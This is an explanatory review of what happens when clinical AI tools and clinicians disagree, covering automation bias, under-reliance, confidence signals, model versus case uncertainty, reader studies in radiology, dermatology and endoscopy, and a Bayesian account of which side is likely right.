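# Conflicting advice from AI tools and human experts in clinical decisions, and the use of model uncertainty

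## What counts as a conflict between an AI tool and a clinician?

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or advice about an individual patient. Early systems ran on fixed rules. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of the field, gives typical examples, such as a program that checks a new prescription for dangerous drug combinations or an alarm that sounds when a measurement crosses a set line. AI tools instead use a model that has learned patterns from past patients, scans or text, and they also advise on decisions that doctors used to make alone, such as naming the disease and choosing the treatment. A conflict occurs when the tool's output, the AI advice, points to one diagnosis or action and the clinician's own judgement points to another.

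Most doctors in the United States now use AI in some form, although far fewer use it for diagnosis. The American Medical Association (AMA), a national doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% "use AI in their practices". However, the survey report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the 81% "any awareness or use". That figure combines the 72% of respondents who named at least one use with another 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The 72% is the better figure to compare with 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, but the comparison is only rough because the AMA changed its questions over that period.

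Only 17% of the doctors surveyed use AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The most common use, at 39%, is to summarise research and standards of care, which can also produce a conflict if the summary recommends something other than what the doctor had planned. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports an estimate by OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' medical questions, that 40% of US doctors use it every day. The company's estimate seems high, given that only 39% of the doctors surveyed use AI for research summaries at all.

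### Four kinds of tool

An image classifier takes a scan, slide or photograph and returns a label ("fracture" or "no fracture"), often with a probability or a coloured patch over the suspicious area. These tools assist diagnostic interpretation, which is also the subject of most of the research. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 140 empirical studies from 2015 to October 2025. Of these, 88 dealt with diagnostic interpretation, 26 with treatment decisions and 20 with screening and triage.

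A risk alert runs in the background. The model uses the patient's electronic record to compute the chance of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and interrupts the clinician once that chance passes a threshold chosen in advance. The screen may show a score, or only a prompt to start a protocol. When false alarms are frequent, staff learn to ignore the true ones too, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue.

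A treatment recommender proposes an action, such as a drug, a dose or an operation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians tried sepsis interfaces that included a recommended plan, forecasts of the patient's course and a display of what other clinicians had done. One participant who had decided against giving fluids was reassured to see that most clinicians had decided the same. The display of other clinicians' choices worked as advice even though it contained no recommendation.

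A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers typed questions in prose. It can list possible diagnoses, give reasons for and against each and suggest next steps, so a clinician may accept one part of an answer and reject another. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured wording conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. In the randomized trial *From Tool to Teammate*, some clinicians consulted the AI for a first opinion and others for a second. A doctor who reads the model's answer first may never form the judgement that would have contradicted it, in which case no conflict is visible.

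### What the conflict is about

The clearest conflict is over a finding, because the clinician and the AI tool cannot both be right. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) opens with a CT scan that a physician judged normal but in which an AI system detected an abnormality.

Their main case is less clear-cut. A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinner, but the doctor would rather give none and watch the patient closely. The conflict is over the threshold for treating the clot, not whether it exists. Guidelines allow either course because the evidence on such small clots is mixed.

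If the doctor had also wanted to treat, the doctor and the software could still have disagreed about the treatment, for example over whether to give a full dose or a short course with less risk of bleeding. The patient's wishes also matter. This patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and fears another bleed, which a doctor can hear at the bedside but the software may have no way to record. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both recommendations are cautious, since one guards against a worse clot and the other against a haemorrhage. A more accurate reading of the scan would not settle which risk to guard against. Patients also differ on such matters. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, a web-based experiment, some radiologists went beyond the AI output and recommended more testing. Participants who generally want more medical care agreed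 with them, while those who generally want less disagreed strongly.

Some conflicts involve two clinicians and an AI tool. For example, two radiologists read the same mammogram and disagree about whether to call the woman back for further tests, and the AI output matches one of them. That match adds little support if the radiologist had already seen the output, or if the model was trained on labels written by like-minded radiologists, because the two opinions are then not fully independent. The output may also match nobody. For *A Step Toward a Global Consensus on Gastric Cancer Resectability*, researchers asked surgeons whether the criteria for operating stay the same after drug treatment for the tumour. Of the surgeons, 31% answered yes and 36% answered yes with cautious use of pathology during the operation, while the AI answer was more conservative for patients who had responded to the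 drugs.

### Which conflicts have a right answer

To establish who was right, researchers need a reference standard, such as a test, a period of follow-up or an expert panel. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach complaint while the hospital's system flags a probable cardiac event. Cardiac tests can largely settle that disagreement. The patient with the small lung clot will receive only one of the two treatments, so no one will see how the other would have turned out. A randomized trial could compare the two policies across many patients, but it would not show which was right for this patient. If the disagreement is about what the patient wants, the patient is the authority.

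Strong and colleagues report that diagnostic studies often had a reference standard, whereas only 4 of the 26 treatment studies measured success by patient outcomes.

Where a reference standard exists, three numbers describe a tool's performance on a yes-or-no question. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of everyone tested who has the disease. A doctor who faces a flag wants to know how likely the flag is to be right, and that depends on all three:

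chance that a flag is right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If a clinic uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to screen 1,000 people, 10 of whom have the disease, the tool will flag 9 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of its 108 flags, about 8%, are right. Among 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic where 30% have the disease, the same tool will flag 270 of the 300 sick patients and 70 of the 700 healthy ones, so 79% of its flags are right. Other things being equal, a doctor who rejects a flag is therefore probably right in the first clinic and probably wrong in the second.

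### Four ways a conflict can end

Suppose researchers collect 100 conflicts between an AI tool and clinicians over a yes-or-no finding. The clinicians write down their answers before they see the tool's advice, and each case has a reference standard. Because only two answers are possible, exactly one side is right in each conflict.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice | Total |
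|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right, clinician's first answer wrong | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Advice wrong, clinician's first answer right | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which clinicians did in 45 + 24 = 69 cases. In 15 cases they kept a wrong answer although the advice was correct, which is called under-reliance. In 16 cases they gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, would appear in these 16 cases. The table does not prove bias in any single case, since a doctor may check bad advice carefully and still find it convincing.

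Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the tool gave no prompt. The table leaves out errors of omission, where clinicians have no advice to follow or reject.

How often clinicians follow advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. The clinicians in the table followed the advice in 61 of the 100 conflicts and ended up right in 69. If they had followed it in 61 conflicts picked at random, they would have been right in about 52 (0.61 × 60 + 0.39 × 40). They would have been right in 60 if they had always followed it, and in 40 if they never had. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) criticizes rates of agreement and switching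 for the same reason and describes two measures that avoid the problem. The first is how often people followed the advice when it was right, here 45 of 60 conflicts, or 75%. The second is how often people kept their own right answer when the advice was wrong, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 tested novices, so these measures have been tried little with experts in the task.

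Conflicts in real data are harder to interpret, because a patient can have any of several diseases and both sides can be wrong. In the reader study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience*, ear specialists and trainees diagnosed endoscope images of the ear and then saw a classifier's suggestion. Their first diagnosis conflicted with the suggestion in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the suggestion in 395 of those conflicts and were right in 379; they rejected it in 104 and were right in 33. They were wrong in the other 71 rejections, but each counts as under-reliance only if the classifier was right, which would have to be checked. The classifier was right in at least 379 of the 499 conflicts, which partly explains why accepting its suggestions so often led to a correct diagnosis on these images.

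### Signals of confidence and kinds of uncertainty

During a conflict, the clinician usually has no reference standard yet, but the tool can supply a confidence signal. This is anything that indicates how likely the advice is to be right, such as a percentage, a colour, a phrase, a set of options or a refusal to answer. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor*, a model that forecasts recovery after a first episode of psychosis, converts its probabilities and their uncertainty into seven verbal grades, from "definite no-remission" through "unsure" to "definite remission". Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a tool is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Researchers can check this only over many cases.

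A model's confidence can be low because of the patient or because of the model itself. Case uncertainty is the first kind, where the patient's data fit several answers. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* describes a model that uses blood markers to estimate the probability that a person is sensitized, meaning that their immune system reacts to allergens. The estimate is 44% for people with mid-range levels of the antibody IgE and normal counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. This reflects case uncertainty because some people with those results are sensitized and others are not.

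Model uncertainty arises because the model has learned too little about cases like this one. In the same study, the estimate for people with low IgE and markedly raised eosinophils rests on only 36 participants, so the interval around it is wide. As a much cruder example, *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* suggests showing a model a chest X-ray and asking it to diagnose a knee injury, to see whether it reports that the relevant information is missing.

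The technical literature calls case uncertainty aleatoric and model uncertainty epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain if the model had unlimited training examples. For example, if a lead on a heart monitor is disconnected, no amount of training recovers the lost signal. Reconnecting the lead does, however, and sources differ on how to classify uncertainty that new information about the patient may resolve. *CURE-AI*, a framework for clinical uncertainty, classifies a need for further tests or history as epistemic, but under the training-data definition it is case uncertainty.

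*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* criticizes most clinical systems for merging model uncertainty and case uncertainty into a single score, although they call for different responses. Model uncertainty is a reason to collect more data, ask an expert or not let the software decide, while case uncertainty is a reason to manage a risk that better software would not remove. The distinction also affects how much the doctor's view should count when it conflicts with the software's output. A specialist who has treated many patients of a rare type may well know things the model has not learned. But when a patient's data truly fit two diagnoses, the specialist has no such advantage unless they know something about the patient that the model lacks.

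## What do clinicians do when the AI contradicts them?

When an AI tool contradicts them, clinicians sometimes accept wrong advice and sometimes reject correct advice. In the experiments that recorded how often clinicians switched to the AI's answer, they did so in about a tenth to about two thirds of conflicts.

### Following wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors with AI training still accept a chatbot's errors. Their randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI), ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to check their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written cases) and could choose whether to look at recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model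 that newer ones have since replaced. Half the doctors could see the original recommendations, and the other half could see a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group had written them. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points in each case for proposing three diagnoses, listing findings for and against each, naming a leading diagnosis and suggesting next steps. Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

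The raw gap between the two averages, 84.9% and 73.3%, is 11.6 points, but the trial's adjusted difference is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted figure comes from a statistical model that estimates what the gap would be if the two groups were alike in other respects. With only 22 doctors on each side, random assignment can easily leave one group a little stronger, or with easier cases among those it finished in time. If the doctors who saw planted errors had such an advantage, the raw averages understated the harm, and the model corrected for this. The correction matters little to the conclusion, because the raw gap lies well inside the confidence interval.

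Both figures average over all six cases, including the three where everyone received sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the raw gap on those cases was about 23 points. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether advice with errors in half the cases was worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm even though it did not prevent it. The doctors did not write down a diagnosis before they consulted GPT-4o, so nobody knows how many abandoned a correct diagnosis and how many never reached one.

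In that trial, doctors could rely only on their own knowledge and ordinary reference sources to detect an error. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians stronger evidence by showing them the outcomes of their own patients. They recruited 223 physicians online, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

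The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the treated and untreated recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

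| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians in the first experiment can be partly excused, because their own treatment choices made the AI classification look correct. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients got better. About 65% of them recovered overall, compared with about 48% of the others. To find the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group.

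That justification doesn't apply to the second experiment, where 70% of every group recovered. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen about 18 of them recover. Physicians still rated the drug as fairly effective, and as more effective for the patients whom the AI label favoured. The high recovery rate probably contributed to their belief that a useless drug worked, since high recovery rates are known to create such illusions without any AI. But only the label can explain why they rated the drug higher for one kind of patient than the other.

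Vinas and colleagues concede that some deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI system had passed any tests, so they may have assumed that it had. That is a fair defence of how they treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of the ratings they gave after 60 outcomes.

### Rejecting right advice

Dermatologists in Germany erred mostly in the other direction. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average. For each image, the dermatologist moved a slider between "definitely benign" (0) and "definitely malignant" (100), then saw the AI rating on the same scale and could move the slider again. The researchers simulated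 the AI, told participants it was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

In 1,384 readings the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The dermatologists corrected 139 of these, or 10%. In another 569 readings the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and they kept their own answer in 487, or 86%. The 86% is weak evidence of good judgement, because the dermatologists rarely changed their answers at all. They adopted the advice in only 11% of conflicts and, by this count, slightly more often when it was wrong (14%) than when it was right (10%).

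The scoring makes the dermatologists look somewhat more stubborn than they were. For a malignant lesion, only a rating above 60 counted as correct, so a dermatologist who moved substantially towards the AI's advice, from 20 to 55, was still scored as staying wrong. Measuring how far they moved the slider towards the advice is more precise but gives a similar result. On average, they moved it about a tenth of the distance, and a little further when the advice was right.

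*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) tested a working AI system, so its mistakes were real. Twenty-two endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, once without the AI and once with it marking suspicious areas in a coloured overlay. The paper's headline figure is that examiners disregarded correct advice in 16% of decisions, but this counts all decisions, including the majority in which examiner and AI agreed. Of the 240 cases in which the unaided diagnosis was wrong and the advice was right, the endoscopists corrected only 86.

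| | Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | Endoscopists (Roser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer wrong, advice right | 1,384 | 240 |
| Of these, corrected | 139 (10%) | 86 (36%) |
| Own answer right, advice wrong | 569 | 70 |
| Of these, given up | 82 (14%) | 20 (29%) |
| Accuracy without the advice | 64% | 69% |
| Accuracy with the advice | 65% | 74% |
| Accuracy of the advice alone | 79% | 85% |

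In both studies, clinicians would have done better if they had accepted every suggestion. Roser and colleagues estimated that the endoscopists could have improved by around 16%. That is too high, because they would also have lost the 55 correct answers they gave when the advice was wrong. The net gain would have been about 11 percentage points, still nearly twice what they gained in practice. Endoscopists often had no specific reason for ignoring the AI and told the researchers that it "did not feel right".

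Trials of language models contain a similar puzzle. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources and others the reference sources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who lacked it. Some of the doctors with access probably read a right answer and rejected it. Others may have asked a narrow question and never seen the model's full diagnosis, so they had no chance to accept it. In an earlier experiment, *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) made sure that every doctor saw the model's advice. Fifty US physicians answered questions about a filmed patient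 with chest pain, read advice from GPT-4 and then reconsidered their answers, which became more accurate.

### Would they treat a colleague's advice differently?

Before chatbots reached the clinic, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021, *Do as AI say*) tested whether attitudes towards computers explain all this, with some doctors trusting them too much and others too little. They gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians from internal or emergency medicine, who read such images often but with less training. Each image came with advice written by human experts, which was correct for six images and incorrect for two. Half the participants were told the advice came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

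Radiologists, but not the other physicians, rated the same advice as lower in quality when they believed an AI system had produced it. Whether the advice was attributed to AI or to a colleague made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. Both groups did significantly worse with incorrect advice, regardless of its supposed source. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other physicians about 38% better.

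Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow any advice that comes with the case. The result also casts doubt on surveys that ask doctors how much they trust AI, since the radiologists followed the supposed AI advice despite their low opinion of it. In real life, a doctor can also question a colleague and hear how sure they are, which the experiment did not allow.

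Individuals differed widely, though each participant saw only two pieces of incorrect advice. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times and another 28% neither time. Among the other physicians, 42% gave the wrong diagnosis both times and 17% neither time. Some of those errors would have happened without any advice, but the study did not measure how many.

### Does expertise protect against bad advice?

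The usual account is that experience protects doctors from bad advice, and the best-known evidence comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

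*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was incorrect, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among very experienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. They were less confident in their own grades, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, a radiology news report.

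A small preprint on autism suggests the same thing. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians real case notes and asked whether they would refer the child for an autism evaluation. For half the cases, software underlined behaviours that match the diagnostic criteria and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training were right in 0 of 4 decisions, and those who had finished training were right in 4 of 6. When the suggestion was correct, the trainees were right in 11 of 16 decisions and the trained clinicians in 9 of 16.

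Ten decisions are far too few to establish a pattern, and one of the two cases with a wrong suggestion was faulty because the researchers had failed to delete a sentence in the notes saying that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not have autism. Two of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion were right. Of the six who read the same notes without the software, three were right and three contradicted the stated diagnosis.

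More experienced doctors can also be less likely to accept correct advice. The more experienced dermatologists kept more of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but they also accepted less of the correct advice when their own answers were wrong. They gained about one percentage point from the AI, as did colleagues with five years of experience or less. In the Barrett's study, the four experts corrected 16 of 57 wrong diagnoses after correct advice (28%), compared with 70 of 183 for the other endoscopists (38%). The experts were no better at resisting wrong advice, giving up 5 of 18 right answers (28%), compared with 15 of 52 for the others (29%).

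The result that least fits the usual account comes from a colonoscopy study. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopists, ten of them experts, watched videos of 504 growths in the bowel and judged whether each was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. They did this first without AI advice and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The AI was a real medical device and was right about 85% of the time when it gave a clear answer.

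The paper measures the effect of advice in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose to 3.2 times their unaided level among experts and 3.7 times among non-experts, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, experts were hurt more, with their odds falling to 0.45 times the unaided level, compared with 0.63 times among non-experts. Given wrong advice, an endoscopist who is right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 64% of the time if affected as much as the experts were, and about 72% if affected as much as the non-experts.

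Reverberi and colleagues suggest that experts were following a cautious policy, because a patient may get cancer if an endoscopist mistakes an adenoma for a harmless growth, while the opposite mistake may lead to an unnecessary procedure. Experts were especially willing to accept the AI's advice when it wrongly identified a growth as an adenoma. With the advice, they missed fewer adenomas but did not raise fewer false alarms, whereas non-experts improved on both. If this explanation is right, some of the experts' apparent errors were decisions that many patients would endorse. It fits the data, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and confirming it would require a study that asks endoscopists for their reasons.

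Expertise therefore seems to make doctors more likely to be right, so they have better reason to reject the AI's advice. It also seems to make some doctors slower to accept correction, and to help doctors judge which mistake would be worse. The balance among these effects depends on the task, which is probably why the studies' results differ.

### Confidence and the task

In the colonoscopy study, endoscopists also rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and guessed how confident the AI was in its output. The device displayed a label that could change from frame to frame, with no percentage, and endoscopists took a steady label as a sign of high confidence and a flickering one as a sign of low confidence. Their guesses tracked the AI's accuracy, which was 91% in cases where they thought its confidence was very high and 67% where they thought it was very low.

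When the AI contradicted the endoscopists, its apparent confidence affected their decisions much more than their own confidence did. They switched to its answer in 89% of conflicts when they judged its confidence very high, but in only 28% when they judged it very low. They switched in 70% of conflicts when their own confidence was very low and in 60% when it was very high. This is close to what one would want, because a doctor should give more weight to whichever opinion is more reliable on the case at hand. It may also explain why their accuracy rose from 77% without the AI to 80% with it.

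The endoscopists in the Barrett's study reacted to a similar cue, the stability of the coloured overlay. It had been stable in 82% of the cases where they changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 38% of the cases where they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Nobody had designed the flicker as a confidence signal in either study, but later trials have tested deliberate signals such as warning colours.

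A clinician's confidence after the advice is a poorer guide. In the autism study, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.31 when the software's suggestion was right and 1.40 when it was wrong. In the Barrett's study, taking the AI away lowered the endoscopists' confidence but not their accuracy. More encouragingly, Gaube and colleagues found that physicians were less confident in wrong diagnoses than in correct ones, and were uneasy about some of the advice they followed.

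The evidence on general trust in AI is also mixed. Among the dermatologists, those who reported more trust in the system followed it more often but no more accurately. They adopted more of its correct advice but also gave up more of their own correct answers. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who considered the AI classification more reliable were not measurably more inclined to treat the patients it favoured, perhaps because nearly all the physicians were already treating them.

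Wrong advice does the most harm on tasks where doctors are least able to check it themselves. In the chest X-ray experiment, two images had abnormalities in places that readers commonly overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. These were among the images where accuracy differed most between correct and incorrect advice. A radiologist who is told that such an image is normal, and who doesn't think to look in those places, has no evidence against the advice.

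Doctors also seem less likely to switch when their own answer is fresh. The dermatologists saw the advice moments after placing the slider, with their first rating still on the screen, and switched in 11% of conflicts. The colonoscopists had given their first diagnosis at least two weeks earlier and switched in about two thirds of conflicts. The studies also differ in many other ways, including the difficulty of the images and whether the AI was real, so the comparison is only suggestive. In two weeks, people can also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice. In the Barrett's study, 11 right diagnoses became wrong in the second round even though the AI had agreed with them.

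### Advice is most useful when it conflicts

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that conflict is the central difficulty in the relationship between doctors and algorithms. An algorithm that is better than a doctor must sometimes disagree with that doctor, or it would only repeat the doctor's mistakes, and its value lies in those disagreements. Yet doctors do not know how to use information that contradicts their beliefs, even when it would lead them to the right answer. More accurate algorithms will therefore not help much by themselves, because someone still has to change the doctor's mind.

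A simple sum shows why the first half of this argument is right for yes-or-no questions. When doctor and AI agree, the advice normally leaves the answer as it was. All the gain or loss in accuracy then comes from conflicts:

change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the advice is right × share of these the doctor corrects) − (share of cases where only the doctor is right × share of these the doctor gives up)

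For the dermatologists, the advice alone was right in 26% of readings and they corrected 10% of those, which adds 2.6 percentage points. They alone were right in 11% of readings and gave up 14% of those, which takes away 1.5. The result is a gain of about 1 point, where perfect use of the advice would have gained 26. For the endoscopists in the Barrett's study, the sum is 23% × 36% minus 7% × 29%, a gain of about 6 points out of a possible 23. (A few changes of mind in cases where the two sides had agreed account for small differences from the accuracies in the table.)

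Marwaha and colleagues want algorithms that change physicians' minds when the physicians are wrong. To do this selectively, an algorithm would have to distinguish its correct advice from its errors, which it does not do. If designers make all advice more persuasive, physicians will correct more of their mistakes but also give up more of their right answers. Whether the overall effect is good depends on how often each side is right. The dermatologists would have benefited, because the cases where only the advice was right outnumbered the cases where only they were right by more than two to one. More persuasive advice would do harm if the tool were less accurate than its users.

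The claim that doctors do not know how to handle a conflict is also too sweeping. The colonoscopists handled theirs fairly well without special instruction. They had a usable hint about when the AI was more likely to be right, which the dermatologists largely lacked. The simulated ratings in the dermatology study varied in strength, but the researchers had set that strength at random, so it did not indicate whether a rating was right and it was sensible to ignore it. Marwaha and colleagues suggest structured protocols, with agreed steps for comparing a doctor's conclusions with an algorithm's, and other researchers have tried explanations of the AI output.

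### What planted errors cannot show

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how often the advice would be wrong. The rate was 50% of cases for the doctors who received planted errors in the GPT-4o trial, 30% in the main set of mammograms, 25% for the chest X-rays and 21% for the skin lesions. Researchers use high error rates because they would otherwise have to recruit thousands of doctors to observe enough errors. As a result, the overall accuracy in such a study does not predict how accurate doctors would be with a tool that has a different error rate. For example, if the inexperienced mammogram readers' accuracy on correct suggestions and their accuracy on incorrect ones had each stayed the same, they would have been right on 62% of images at the experiment's 30% error rate, but on 77% at a 5% error rate.

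Even that projection assumes that people check just as carefully when errors are rare, and they may well check less. A radiologist who has seen 500 correct suggestions in a row has good reason to trust the next one, and is then less likely to notice if it is wrong. Short experiments cannot reproduce this, although Dratsch and colleagues made a start by beginning with 10 images for which the AI's suggestions were correct. Short experiments also cannot show the opposite effect, where staff learn over months of using a tool which cases it gets wrong.

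Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. Küper and colleagues chose the images with wrong advice at random, so some of the wrong advice will have been about lesions that any dermatologist would recognize. A real classifier tends to fail on unusual or ambiguous images, where the dermatologist is likely to be unsure too. With chatbots, the errors that researchers plant may instead be more serious or harder to spot than the ones the chatbot makes on its own. The Barrett's and colonoscopy studies avoid this problem because they used the systems' own mistakes.

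The setting is also artificial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized evidence on language models comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas in a consultation the doctor is still asking questions when the advice arrives. A doctor who doubts the AI's advice about a real patient can examine the patient again, order a test, call a colleague or wait a day. A participant with six vignettes and 75 minutes can do little of this. But participants are also rested and uninterrupted, and their mistakes cannot harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit. It is hard to say in which direction these differences bias the results.

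The limited evidence from ordinary care suggests that the problem is real. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites research on the automatic readings from electrocardiogram machines. When the machine wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

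## Who is more likely to be right when the two disagree?

The answer depends on how accurate the clinician and the AI tool are, but also on how common the disease is and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. An example with invented figures shows how. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease. The clinician has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the AI has 85% for both. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to miss the disease in patients whom the clinician misses than in other sick patients, and the same goes for false alarms. Among 10,000 patients, the results would be:

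| Clinician | AI | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 680 | 135 | 83% |
| Negative | Positive | 170 | 1,215 | 12% |
| Positive | Negative | 120 | 765 | 14% |
| Negative | Negative | 30 | 6,885 | 0.4% |

Agreement between the AI tool and the human expert gives the clinician a lot of information. When they disagree, their assessments nearly cancel out, leaving the chance of disease close to the 10% it was before either assessment.

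The clinician is right in 1,335 of the 2,270 conflicts, or 59%. That average is a poor guide to any single conflict, because whoever says the patient is healthy, clinician or AI, is right about 87% of the time. Most patients at this clinic are healthy. If half of them had the disease, whoever said it was present would be right slightly more than half the time.

A patient with an 87% chance of being healthy may still need a test. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard rule: act if the odds of disease are greater than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If missing the disease is ten times as bad as an unnecessary test, the clinician should order the test whenever the chance of disease is above 9%, as it is in both kinds of conflict. If a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold rises to 17%,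 and the chance of disease is below it in both kinds. Testing everyone with at least one positive opinion finds 970 of the 1,000 sick patients but also tests 2,115 healthy people. Testing only those with two positive opinions finds 680 of the sick patients and tests 135 healthy people.

### Likelihood ratios and confidence

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the share of sick people who get a certain result divided by the share of healthy people who get it. In the example, the AI flags 85% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 5.7. The clinician gives a negative opinion on 20% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, a ratio of 0.22. Ratios above 1 make the disease more likely and ratios below 1 make it less likely. If the errors are independent, the ratios can simply be multiplied:

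odds after both opinions = odds before × likelihood ratio of the AI's result × likelihood ratio of the clinician's opinion

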